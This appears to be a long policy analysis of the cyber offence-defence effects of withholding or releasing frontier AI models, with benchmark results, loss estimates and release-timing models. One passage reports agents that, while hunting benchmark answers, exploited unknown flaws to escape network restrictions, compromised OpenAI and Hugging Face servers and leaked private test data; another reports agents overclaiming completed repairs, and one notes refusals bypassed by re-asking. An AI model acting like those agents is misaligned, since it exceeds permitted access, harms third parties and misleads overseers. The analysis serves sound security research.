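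By October, attackers no longer needed a withheld model to turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's experiments with GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model. The model produced working exploits against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, before users had received the fixes. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparation and trials, and the fastest took 12 hours. Similar spending on Chrome produced no successful attack. Mozilla has since repaired another flaw that the latest attacks depended on, which should make new ones harder.

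Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so some fixes still reach users much more than 12 hours after they are made. Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them. That would keep attackers from learning about flaws early by reading the fixes in public code, but attackers could still find the flaws after release by comparing the old and new versions of a compiled program, as Mythos Preview did with Windows.

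### What faster attackers do to the value of an early finding

Faster rediscovery makes early access to a model more valuable and slow patching more expensive. Suppose a withheld model would have found a flaw 180 days before defenders otherwise would, and exploitation would cost $50 million. The flaw stays secret until the affected company has installed the fix, either 10 or 120 days after the flaw is found.

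| Attackers' discoveries per year | Value of the earlier finding, 10-day fix | Value of the earlier finding, 120-day fix | Extra loss from a 120-day fix after an early finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | $1.5 million | $1.4 million | $0.9 million |
| 0.2 | $4.7 million | $4.4 million | $2.9 million |
| 1 | $18.9 million | $14.0 million | $12.7 million |

At the lowest rate of discovery by attackers, a slow fix hardly changes the value of finding a flaw early. At one discovery a year, a slow fix removes about a quarter of that value, because attackers often find the flaw before the company has fixed it.

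The table leaves out other defenders, who may find the flaw first. As Sistany notes in discussing Rescorla's argument, a finding is worth less than it seems if someone else would have made it anyway. Suppose attackers find the flaw at a rate of 0.05 a year and other defenders at 0.15, and that defenders fix it at once. The 180-day head start is then worth $1.2 million. If AI makes both groups ten times faster, the head start is worth $7.8 million. The ratio between the two rates is the same, but attackers are now more likely to find the flaw first within those 180 days.

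Over a longer period, speeding up attackers' and defenders' searches equally would make no difference if repairs were instant, since attackers would reach the flaw first 25% of the time at either speed. But if other defenders need 90 days to install a fix, the chance that attackers use the flaw before the fix is installed rises from 26% to 34%. Faster searching helps attackers more than defenders when repairs take as long as before.

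Once a fix is public, how quickly attackers write an exploit determines how much of the installation period is dangerous. Suppose the owners of 1,000 machines install a fix at a steady pace over 60 days. If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, the machines are exposed to it for a total of 7,500 system-days. If attackers need one day, the total is about 29,000, nearly four times as many.

These two changes have opposite effects on Rescorla's comparison. In the earlier example with two years of use left, attackers had an 18% chance of finding the flaw themselves, and publishing it was better than keeping quiet only if that chance exceeded 20%. If AI doubles both the discovery rate and the public losses, both the chance and the threshold rise to 33%, so the two choices still lead to roughly equal expected losses. If the discovery rate rises fivefold while public losses only double, attackers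 have a 63% chance of finding the flaw, and keeping quiet leads to much larger expected losses than publishing.

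## Whether the same model helps attackers or defenders more

A public release speeds up both attackers and defenders, so whether withholding a model does more harm than good depends on which side would gain more from its release. Researchers study this question as the offence-defence balance, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. The same report warns that defensive AI can shift the balance unpredictably.

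### What the balance measures

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) expresses the offense-defense balance as the defender's spending divided by the least an attacker must spend to expect a given level of success. A higher ratio means easier attacks. If a bank spends $10 million on security and a gang would need to spend $2 million to expect to steal its customer records, the ratio is 5.

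Some earlier definitions assumed that the ratio stays the same at every level of spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the example of a border wall to show why it may not. A wall along half the border does little good, because the invader attacks through the gap. Doubling the spending closes the gap and makes the wall much more than twice as useful.

Rebecca Slayton argued in 2017, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, that the balance depends not only on technology but also on how capable each organisation is and how much each side values the outcome. Her main case was Stuxnet, the malware with which the US and Israel sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. The main expense was learning how the centrifuges worked, which required traditional espionage. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, International Security's summary of the argument, Slayton estimates that Stuxnet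 delayed Iran's programme by less than three months and judges that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran.

Slayton concludes that the balance can be judged only for specific operations between specific opponents. Stuxnet is an unusual case because it required knowledge of centrifuges, while most criminals want data or money. But the point that the balance depends on the organisations involved fits the patching data, in which some owners install a fix within days and others take most of a year. The same model would therefore protect some owners much better than others, so an estimate should treat fast and slow patchers separately.

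In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, collects arguments for how AI could change the current balance between attackers and defenders, without deciding which side will gain. He leaves aside the question of who has the advantage online now, on which scholars lean towards attackers but do not agree. The change is also what matters when assessing the effect of withholding a model, because any advantage attackers already have exists whether or not a developer releases it.

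### When more searching helps defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe built a simple model of two sides searching the same software. Suppose it contains N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D. If the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, the expected number of flaws that only the attackers know is

A × (1 − D/N)

If software has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, attackers have 9 that defenders don't know about. If each side finds 30, attackers have 21. If each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, because defenders have found almost all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. With equal effort on both sides, the attackers' advantage peaks when each side finds half of the flaws.

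The same numbers show how withholding a model can do either net harm or net good. In the table, whoever has the new model finds three times as many flaws as they would without it.

| Flaws only attackers know | Each side finds 10 without the model | Each side finds 30 without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the model | 9 | 21 |
| Only defenders have it | 7 | 3 |
| Both sides have it | 21 | 9 |
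| Gross loss from withholding it from everyone | 2 | 18 |
| Attackers' gain that withholding prevents | 14 | 6 |
| Net cost of withholding | −12 | 12 |

Withholding the model leaves attackers with 12 fewer secret flaws than releasing it would if both sides start with few findings, but 12 more if they start with more findings. Releasing it only to defenders gives the best result in both cases. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also finds that defenders gain from a head start but not from a model that both sides receive at the same time.

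The turning point exists only if defenders can get close to finding every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and they note that in practice defenders would have to find flaws faster than developers introduce them. Keeping ahead of developers is more plausible for a small, stable library than for a browser that changes every week. If the supply of flaws is practically unlimited, as Spring argued, the number of flaws known only to attackers keeps rising as search effort increases.

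The model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, which makes it too pessimistic for defenders. If both sides found the same flaws in the same order, attackers who searched no harder than defenders would never know of a flaw that defenders had not found. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that automated tools might overlap more in the flaws they find than people do, which would favour defenders. The rediscovery tests suggest that this holds better for source code than for compiled programs.

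A more serious problem is that the model treats every flaw defenders find as harmless, when they also have to repair it. If they repair only a share f of their findings, and both sides find x flaws, attackers have x × (1 − f × x/N) usable flaws. This number eventually falls as x grows only if f is above one half. Mozilla repaired all of its Mythos Preview findings, while volunteer maintainers probably repaired no more than 39%, even of older reports. At 39%, more searching by both sides would help attackers at every stage, with usable flaws rising from about 10 to 26 and then to 58 as each side goes from 10 findings to 30 and then 90.

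The argument also assumes that defenders make the investment at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that attackers gain an advantage if they spend more and their targets spend nothing. The paper is about "trailing-edge" organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes them as under-resourced, with old systems, and says they face stronger attackers but cannot absorb AI defences. A release exposes these organisations to nearly all of the attackers' gain but gives them little of the defenders' gain, unless a supplier uses the model on their behalf.

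### What cheap attacks do to the value of discovery

Attackers can also benefit more from an unreliable model than defenders can. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers tolerate repeated failure, so they can profit from a few successes when attempts are cheap. If an attempt costs $10 and one in a hundred succeeds, each success costs $1,000. A maintainer could not accept patches that worked one time in a hundred. Attackers have less of an advantage in finding vulnerabilities, because defenders can also run a cheap search many times, although someone has to check the results.

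Lower attack costs also change what defenders should spend on. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who chooses how fast to discover and respond to problems, and an attacker who then decides how hard to try. At the lowest attack cost tested, the best plan spent nothing extra on discovery. It reduced the expected time under compromise by 62%, and total costs by 38%, compared with a plan that could improve only discovery. When attacks cost twice as much, the best plan improved both discovery and response. The chance of a compromise was the same as under the discovery-only plan, but the compromise lasted less than half as long.

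These results are in abstract units, so they indicate the direction of the effect but not its size. They suggest that slow detection and recovery hurt a defender who faces many low-effort attacks more than lacking a flaw-finding model does. If the withheld model would also speed up response, a count of flaws would understate the loss from withholding it.

### Tests of attack and repair on the same software

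*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct comparison. In each pair of tasks, one AI agent had to exploit a flaw and another had to repair the same flaw without breaking the program. The flaws in the study's five software environments had no public description or fix, so the agents could not look up the answer. Four environments contained flaws that the researchers had investigated themselves, and the fifth was a protocol variant that they had constructed.

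The researchers tested seven combinations of model and harness, with three hours for each task. Programs they wrote scored each result from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Attack scores were higher than repair scores in three environments and lower in two. Models also differed, with Claude Opus 5 scoring higher on attack (0.60) than repair (0.22) and GPT-5.6 Sol scoring higher on repair (0.23) than attack (0.13). Safeguards may have lowered some attack scores, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model lacked the skill. The open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched Opus 5 on attack, at 0.59, and had the highest repair score, at 0.32. Withholding a stronger model therefore does not deprive attackers of the abilities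 tested here.

Heldt and colleagues also tested three older systems on 209 published memory errors. They counted an attack as successful if it reproduced the error's visible effects, and a repair as successful if the program still built and those effects stopped.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

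The effect of withholding a model depends on how much it improves on the next-best model. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex are the fairest pair to compare because they ran in the same harness. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 40 more attacks but only 3 more repairs. If every improvement followed this pattern, releasing better models would mostly help attackers. But this comparison covers only two models and known flaws, and both models received crash diagnostics showing what had gone wrong. Defenders would normally have to find the flaw first, and the test did not measure how much a better model helps with that.

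Whether attack or repair scores were higher also depended on the type of flaw. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 errors in which a program uses memory it has already released, but repaired only 11. In two sets of cryptographic tasks, repair scores were higher on average than attack scores.

Defenders usually know their own software better than outsiders do, and the study gives a rough idea of how much that helps. When the researchers told agents where in the code to look, repair scores rose by 0.11 to 0.19 in three of the five nonpublic environments and stayed the same in the other two. Agents were poor judges of their own repairs. In the nonpublic cases with a known score, agents claimed 12 complete repairs, 9 of which did not earn full credit.

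### Whether repairs survive another attack

Heldt and colleagues then let attackers respond to the repairs. The software stayed unchanged during each test interval. The original exploit had stopped working in 524 intervals, and in 92 of these (18%) at least one other exploit still succeeded. This is not the failure rate of finished patches, because in some intervals the repair was still unfinished, and many intervals came from the same continuing sessions.

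It can still serve as a sensitivity test. If 18% of fixes left another usable exploit, the value of the extra finding in the earlier example would fall from $0.34 million to about $0.28 million.

Defenders did much worse in a harder contest. In each of 117 rounds, a defending agent changed the code and an attacking agent then responded. The attacker won 115 rounds. It could read the patch, as it could in an open-source project. But it also won whenever the repair failed to build or broke a legitimate function, so some of the 115 wins may not have involved a successful attack. The researchers reviewed only five rounds closely enough to tell what had happened to the patch.

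The study shows that a model's skill at attack is a poor guide to its skill at repair, and that stopping one exploit does not prove a program safe. It cannot show which side would gain more from a release. The researchers chose software in their own areas of expertise, and a repair score of 0.5 is not equivalent to an attack score of 0.5. The tests also did not require attacking agents to escape detection or turn access into money, or defending agents to get thousands of owners to install a patch.

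An earlier set of contests looks better for defenders. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests in which defending agents patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. When the organisers also required defenders to keep services running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. *Certifying Ghosts* calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to distinguish equal performance from a moderate advantage for either side.

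### How researchers estimate attacker uplift

Tests of skill do not measure how much extra damage attackers would do, so researchers estimate the damage by breaking attacks into parts. The most detailed attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Malcolm Murray, Steve Barrett and colleagues. It covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one, it calculates the expected yearly loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success.

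An attacker must complete every step of an attack, such as getting in, running code and moving to other machines, so small improvements at each step multiply. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 8% of the time. Raising each step's success rate to 70% more than doubles that, to 17%.

A model that only finds flaws would have a smaller effect, because attackers often have another way in. Anterola and colleagues combine two routes for the first step, phishing and exploiting a vulnerability. If phishing works half the time and exploiting a vulnerability works 20% of the time, at least one of them works 60% of the time. A model that doubled the success of the vulnerability route to 40% would raise this to only 70%.

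No data link a model's test scores to real attacks, so Murray, Barrett and colleagues asked experts. Nine of the 43 they approached agreed. The experts estimated each term for AI systems of increasing ability, discussed their reasons and then estimated again. This took so much work that the human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts.

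On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts therefore predicted a much larger rise in total losses, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. If the simulated experts also underestimated quantities for the other eight results, those results are too low.

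The researchers found that the AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Losses fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data, which lowered the averages. No single factor explained the increase. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The models they considered were also much weaker than the Mythos class.

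### Dollar figures for a Mythos-class model

Anterola and colleagues apply the same structure to Mythos Preview. They start from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's estimate of $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime losses without AI, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten types of attack and add the attempts that AI would make possible.

For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, and $4 million of damage per success. AI adds 10% more attempts, and 60% of these succeed:

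0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

Together, the ten types add $67.9 billion a year if the model is public. The researchers then scale this total for other forms of release.

| Form of release | Added losses per year |
|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted access | $0.3 billion |
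| Use inside the company only | Less than $0.01 billion |

On these figures, vetting users instead of offering filtered public access would prevent about $39 billion of losses a year. That result depends on how well vetting keeps criminals out. The researchers assume, without measurements to support either number, that vetting leaves only 0.1% of the exposure to low-skilled attackers and 9% of the exposure to the most capable states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

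The $67.9 billion also overstates what withholding Mythos Preview prevented, because attackers could use other models. By the same method, a model at the level of GPT-5.5 adds $55.9 billion. The $12 billion difference is closer to the attacker uplift that withholding Mythos Preview prevented.

Even that difference depends on one small test. The 60% success rate comes from a later round of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, in which Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 earlier. With the earlier result, the difference between the two models would be $3 billion instead of $12 billion. Anterola and colleagues also multiply the success probabilities of the individual steps in such an attack and get 8.4%, about a seventh of the rate they use, but they don't resolve the discrepancy.

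Attacks that require new flaws in well-protected organisations contribute almost nothing to the total, about $0.06 billion. The researchers assume that less skilled groups would make the additional attempts and that only 1% would succeed. At the 20% success rate of existing attacks of this kind, the contribution would be $1.25 billion. A flaw-finding model should affect these attacks most directly, but this part of the estimate has the least evidence.

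### The missing estimate for defenders

Both studies leave out most of what defenders would do with AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues did not model new defences because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders would. Anterola and colleagues set the defensive benefit to zero and call a parallel model of it "necessary work."

They do test how much this omission could matter. About 73% of their $67.9 billion in added losses comes from phishing, simple malware, email fraud and ransomware attacks on small firms, where they judge defensive AI to be most mature. If defenders prevented three quarters of the added losses from these attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, or to $18.25 billion if they prevented all of them.

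This test still understates what defenders could gain, because it counts only the losses that AI adds. A defender who repairs a flaw also stops attackers who would have used it without AI. With $500 billion of existing losses and $67.9 billion of added ones, defenders would break even by preventing 12% of the total. If the relevant increase is only the $12 billion beyond what GPT-5.5 would add, they would break even at about 2%.

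Finding flaws can prevent only some of these losses. Verizon traced 31% of breaches to an exploited flaw. If those breaches caused 31% of losses, defenders would have to prevent about 39% of the losses from them to offset the full $67.9 billion, or 7% to offset $12 billion. Preventing 7% looks achievable for companies that repair flaws quickly, but much less so for owners who leave known flaws open for months. The $500 billion also includes security spending, which finding more flaws might not reduce, so the percentages defenders would need to prevent are probably somewhat higher.

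### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Real attacks provide only a limited check on these estimates. The clearest documented case of AI agents finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real systems began with OpenAI's agents, not a criminal. Heldt and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards were looking for the solutions to a benchmark. The agents exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities to get around network restrictions, then compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure and servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also copied private test data into a public dataset.

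The incident confirms that the skills measured in tests can work against real companies. Estimates of attacker uplift count people who misuse a model, so they don't cover this case. Vetting customers would not have prevented it either, because the agents belonged to the developer. Estimates of the losses prevented by withholding a model should therefore exclude such accidents, which can happen even when only the developer has access.

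The available counts show a modest change for ordinary attackers. VulnCheck's total of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% in the first half of 2026. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI increases the number of attempts by 2% to 20%, depending on the type of attack. These figures are similar in size but measure different things, since attackers can use one flaw in thousands of attempts.

A lack of reported attacks is also weak evidence that none happened. Murray, Barrett and colleagues note that attackers publish little about their attacks, that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and that nobody can report an attack that went undetected. Investigators may also be unable to tell whether an attacker used AI.

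VulnCheck's counts also come almost entirely from months when Mythos-class models were withheld, so they cannot measure how many more attacks a release would have caused. Attack data from the months since GLM-5.3's release would be a better test, although that model is still weaker than the ones developers withhold.

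## How long withholding delays each side, and when to release

A restriction keeps a model's abilities from people only until they obtain a comparable model. This wait, called the substitute lag, limits both the attacks a restriction can prevent and the defensive value that can be lost. In the one-flaw example, a company that installed a fix 60 days later because it lacked the model lost $0.8 million on average. If it had to wait five and a half months for a comparable model, it would lose about $2.2 million.

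### Measurements of the substitute lag

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each leading open-weight model with closed models that score about the same and counts the months between their releases. The lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

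The lower end comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as vulnerability research, reverse engineering and cryptography. Only eight require an expert, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Open-weight models were further behind on long attacks. AISI gave each model ten attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which puts it almost seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model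 that stalls lacks the skill for that step or the ability to follow a long plan.

All the closed models in these comparisons came out before April, so the results could not show how soon open-weight developers would match the jump that Mythos Preview made. They had not matched it by late July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written jointly by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, while the strongest US models completed 28.5. It could not use any of 41 browser flaws to run an attacker's own code, which the strongest models managed for 20 flaws on average. But Kimi K3 completed the full network attack in one of ten attempts, which no model had done before Mythos Preview.

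Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes similar progress on CyScenarioBench, another test of long attacks. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did a few months later, though the strongest closed models were still more reliable.

An open-weight model has reached the Mythos level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports similar results for the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulation. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

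Epoch AI's estimate is similar, at six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases it on GLM-5.3's score on an index of cyber tests. Epoch AI's index of general ability shows an average lag of four months since January 2026, so open-weight models may be slightly further behind in hacking than in other skills.

| Open-weight model | Test | Lag behind closed models |
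|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI's internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Long network attack | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long network attack | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new simulated networks | About 5 months |

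### Why some groups wait longer than others

Release dates show when a substitute exists, but some groups can use it much sooner than others. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model. Commey notes that the company recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. A criminal group or a small hospital would probably have to rent access from a hosting company instead.

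Renting a model can be cheap. At advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's long attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could try about 70 times with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, although repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls. Safeguards made little difference, since DeepSeek V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally and AISI got around the refusals by asking again.

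A substitute may also be good enough for one task but not another. Lawfare cites a safety evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in late January 2026, only one to two months after the closed models it was compared with. Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An attacker who wants help running a known attack may therefore barely have to wait, while one who wants to find new flaws waits longer.

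The first substitute for a withheld model may be another closed model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded from AISI's tests that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. Epoch AI pointed out that some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, so that conclusion was partly premature. A closed rival shortens the wait much more for defenders than for criminals, because its developer can monitor users and block attacks.

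Attackers can also steal a model's weights, buy access through an intermediary, or distil the model by training a new one on its answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology. If distillation is an important route, withholding a model may lengthen the lag, because competitors get fewer answers to train on.

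In Commey's model, the rates of independent routes add. If open-weight developers deliver a substitute after 5.5 months on average, their rate is about 2.2 a year. Adding a leak that would happen on average once every five years raises the total to 2.4 and shortens the average wait to only 5 months. The fastest route affects the wait most, and in 2026 that was usually the next open-weight release.

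### The best deadline for publishing a flaw

Economists studied the value of temporarily withholding vulnerability information long before AI could find flaws. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor that decides when to release a patch. The secrecy period acts as a deadline, and the best one gives the vendor time to write the patch while still pressing it to hurry.

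An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a secret flaw costs customers $10,000 a day on average, because attackers may find it, and a published, unpatched flaw costs them $200,000 a day. The vendor bears only a tenth of these losses. Producing a patch in n days costs the vendor $36 million divided by n, so working faster is more expensive. The vendor chooses the patch date that minimizes the sum of this cost and its share of the losses.

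| Policy | Patch released after | Cost of the patch | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish immediately | 42 days | $0.8 million | $8.5 million | $9.3 million |
| 60-day deadline | 60 days | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| 90-day deadline | 90 days | $0.4 million | $0.9 million | $1.3 million |
| No deadline | 190 days | $0.2 million | $1.9 million | $2.1 million |

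Without a deadline, the vendor patches slowly because each extra day costs it only $1,000. Immediate publication makes the vendor work faster, but customers are exposed until the patch is ready. With a 60-day deadline, the vendor finishes the patch in time because it would lose $20,000 for each day it was late.

The best deadline is shorter when attackers find flaws faster. If AI made attackers ten times as likely to find the secret flaw, the vendor would release its patch after 60 days on its own, so the usual 90-day deadline would have no effect. The best deadline would be 42 days, reducing the total from $6.6 million to $5.1 million. A shorter deadline would fail because missing it would be cheaper for the vendor than working faster.

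In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Canann (2019) concludes, similarly to Rescorla, that disclosure can be the best policy only if attackers can search for flaws with little effort. AI reduces that effort, so it should strengthen the case for disclosure, provided enough users install the update.

Commey compares a head start on a model to the secret period before a flaw is published. During a head start, defenders must finish their repairs while attackers may obtain a substitute model, much as a vendor must fix a flaw while attackers may rediscover it. The comparison suggests announcing an end date, which would give approved defenders a reason to hurry. Anthropic set no such date when it introduced Mythos Preview in April. But no patch can end the danger from a model, as it can for a single flaw. When the head start ends, attackers can use the model to look for every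 flaw that defenders have missed.

### What a release adds for each group

Commey's own model, published in July 2026, asks who would gain most from a release. Each group obtains an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance that it still has none after t years is exp(−λt). A release would give every group the model at once, so it raises a group's expected capability at time t by

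q × exp(−λt)

where q measures how useful the model is to that group. The table uses Commey's rates, which are illustrative.

| Group | λ | Average wait | Added after six months | Added after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 12.6 months | 0.62q | 0.39q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 17.1 months | 0.70q | 0.50q |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Very long | About q | About q |

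If the model is equally useful to everyone, releasing it helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, because those attackers are more likely than defenders to have obtained a substitute anyway. It helps opportunists most, because they would otherwise have nothing comparable.

Gains in capability alone do not show whether to release the model, because the same gain can do different amounts of good or harm. Suppose the full capability would let defenders prevent $100 million in losses, sophisticated attackers cause $60 million and opportunists cause $40 million. A release after six months would add about $70 million of protection and $77 million of harm. If opportunists could cause only $20 million, the harm would be $57 million and the release would do more good than harm. Publishing the weights carries a separate risk, because the developer cannot take them back.

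Which group gains more from a release can also depend on when it happens. In Commey's main example, the model has a usefulness of 1.10 for sophisticated attackers and 0.95 for defenders. A release after six months would add slightly more for these attackers (0.68) than for defenders (0.67), but a release after a year would add more for defenders (0.47) than for these attackers (0.43).

Commey then compared four policies: vetted access, a head start followed by publication, immediate publication of the weights with safeguards, and publication with minimal restrictions. In 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards was best in 43.6%, a head start in 31.3%, vetted access in 18.3% and minimally restricted publication in 6.8%. These shares depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Vetted access was best in 32.3% of cases with a wider range of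 values and in 7.7% with a narrower one. The expected amount of opportunistic misuse made a particularly large difference, with vetted access best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range and 38.2% in the highest.

The average waits of 12.6 and 17.1 months look too long now that open-weight models have a measured lag of four to seven months. When a developer publishes weights, all groups get the substitute on the same day, whereas Commey assumes that their waits are independent. If an equally good open-weight model appears after five months, releasing the withheld model at the start adds to capability only during those five months, though any resulting harm or protection may outlast them.

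### When a head start works

A head start is useful to defenders only if they deploy protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ a year and the head start lasts τ years, Commey gives the chance of success as

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. The first factor is the chance that defenders finish before attackers get a substitute, if the head start never ends. The second is the chance that one of the two happens before the planned release. In the table, "deploy" means getting a fix installed rather than getting access to the model.

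| Average time defenders need to deploy | Attackers wait 12.6 months, head start of 6 months | Attackers wait 12.6 months, head start of 12 months | Attackers wait 5.5 months, head start of 6 months | Attackers wait 5.5 months, head start of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 93% | 93% | 85% | 85% |
| 4.8 months | 60% | 70% | 48% | 53% |
| 24 months | 18% | 26% | 14% | 17% |

The middle row uses Commey's deployment rate of 2.5 a year. With the measured lag, doubling the head start raises the chance of success from 48% to 53%, while halving the deployment time from 4.8 to 2.4 months raises it to 68%. Funding repairs may therefore help more than extending the restriction. Firms that take two years to deploy gain little from either head start.

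The formula understates the value of a predictable lag because it assumes attackers could obtain a substitute as early as the first day. That could happen through theft but is unlikely through a competitor's release. If the substitute always arrived after exactly 5.5 months, defenders who need 4.8 months on average would finish in time in 68% of cases during a 12-month head start, instead of 53%.

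Even success by this measure protects only the software that approved defenders cover. Commey therefore recommends tying the end of a head start to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a date alone.

### A game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker

Landolt and colleagues (July 2026) try to calculate how long defenders' head start should last. In their game, a laboratory moves first and chooses whether to release a new model to everyone, keep it from everyone, or give it to the defender some weeks before a public release. The defender and the attacker then compete over up to three flaws, taking one action each week.

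The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch. One ninth of the users then install it each week. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can also work backwards from a released patch. Each step's weekly chance of success depends on the model. A step with a 25% chance takes four weeks on average.

Landolt and colleagues estimate that moving from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview raised the weekly chance of finding a flaw from 22% to 31%, writing an exploit from 14% to 26%, writing a patch from 24% to 31%, and testing the patch from 29% to 37%. Adding up the average waits for these steps gives the following times for one flaw.

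| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has a working exploit after | Defender releases a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; both sides use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

With the older model, the attacker is ready about a week and a half before the patch. If both sides get Mythos Preview, they both work faster, but the attacker's lead grows to three weeks. If only the defender has it, the patch comes out before the attacker is ready.

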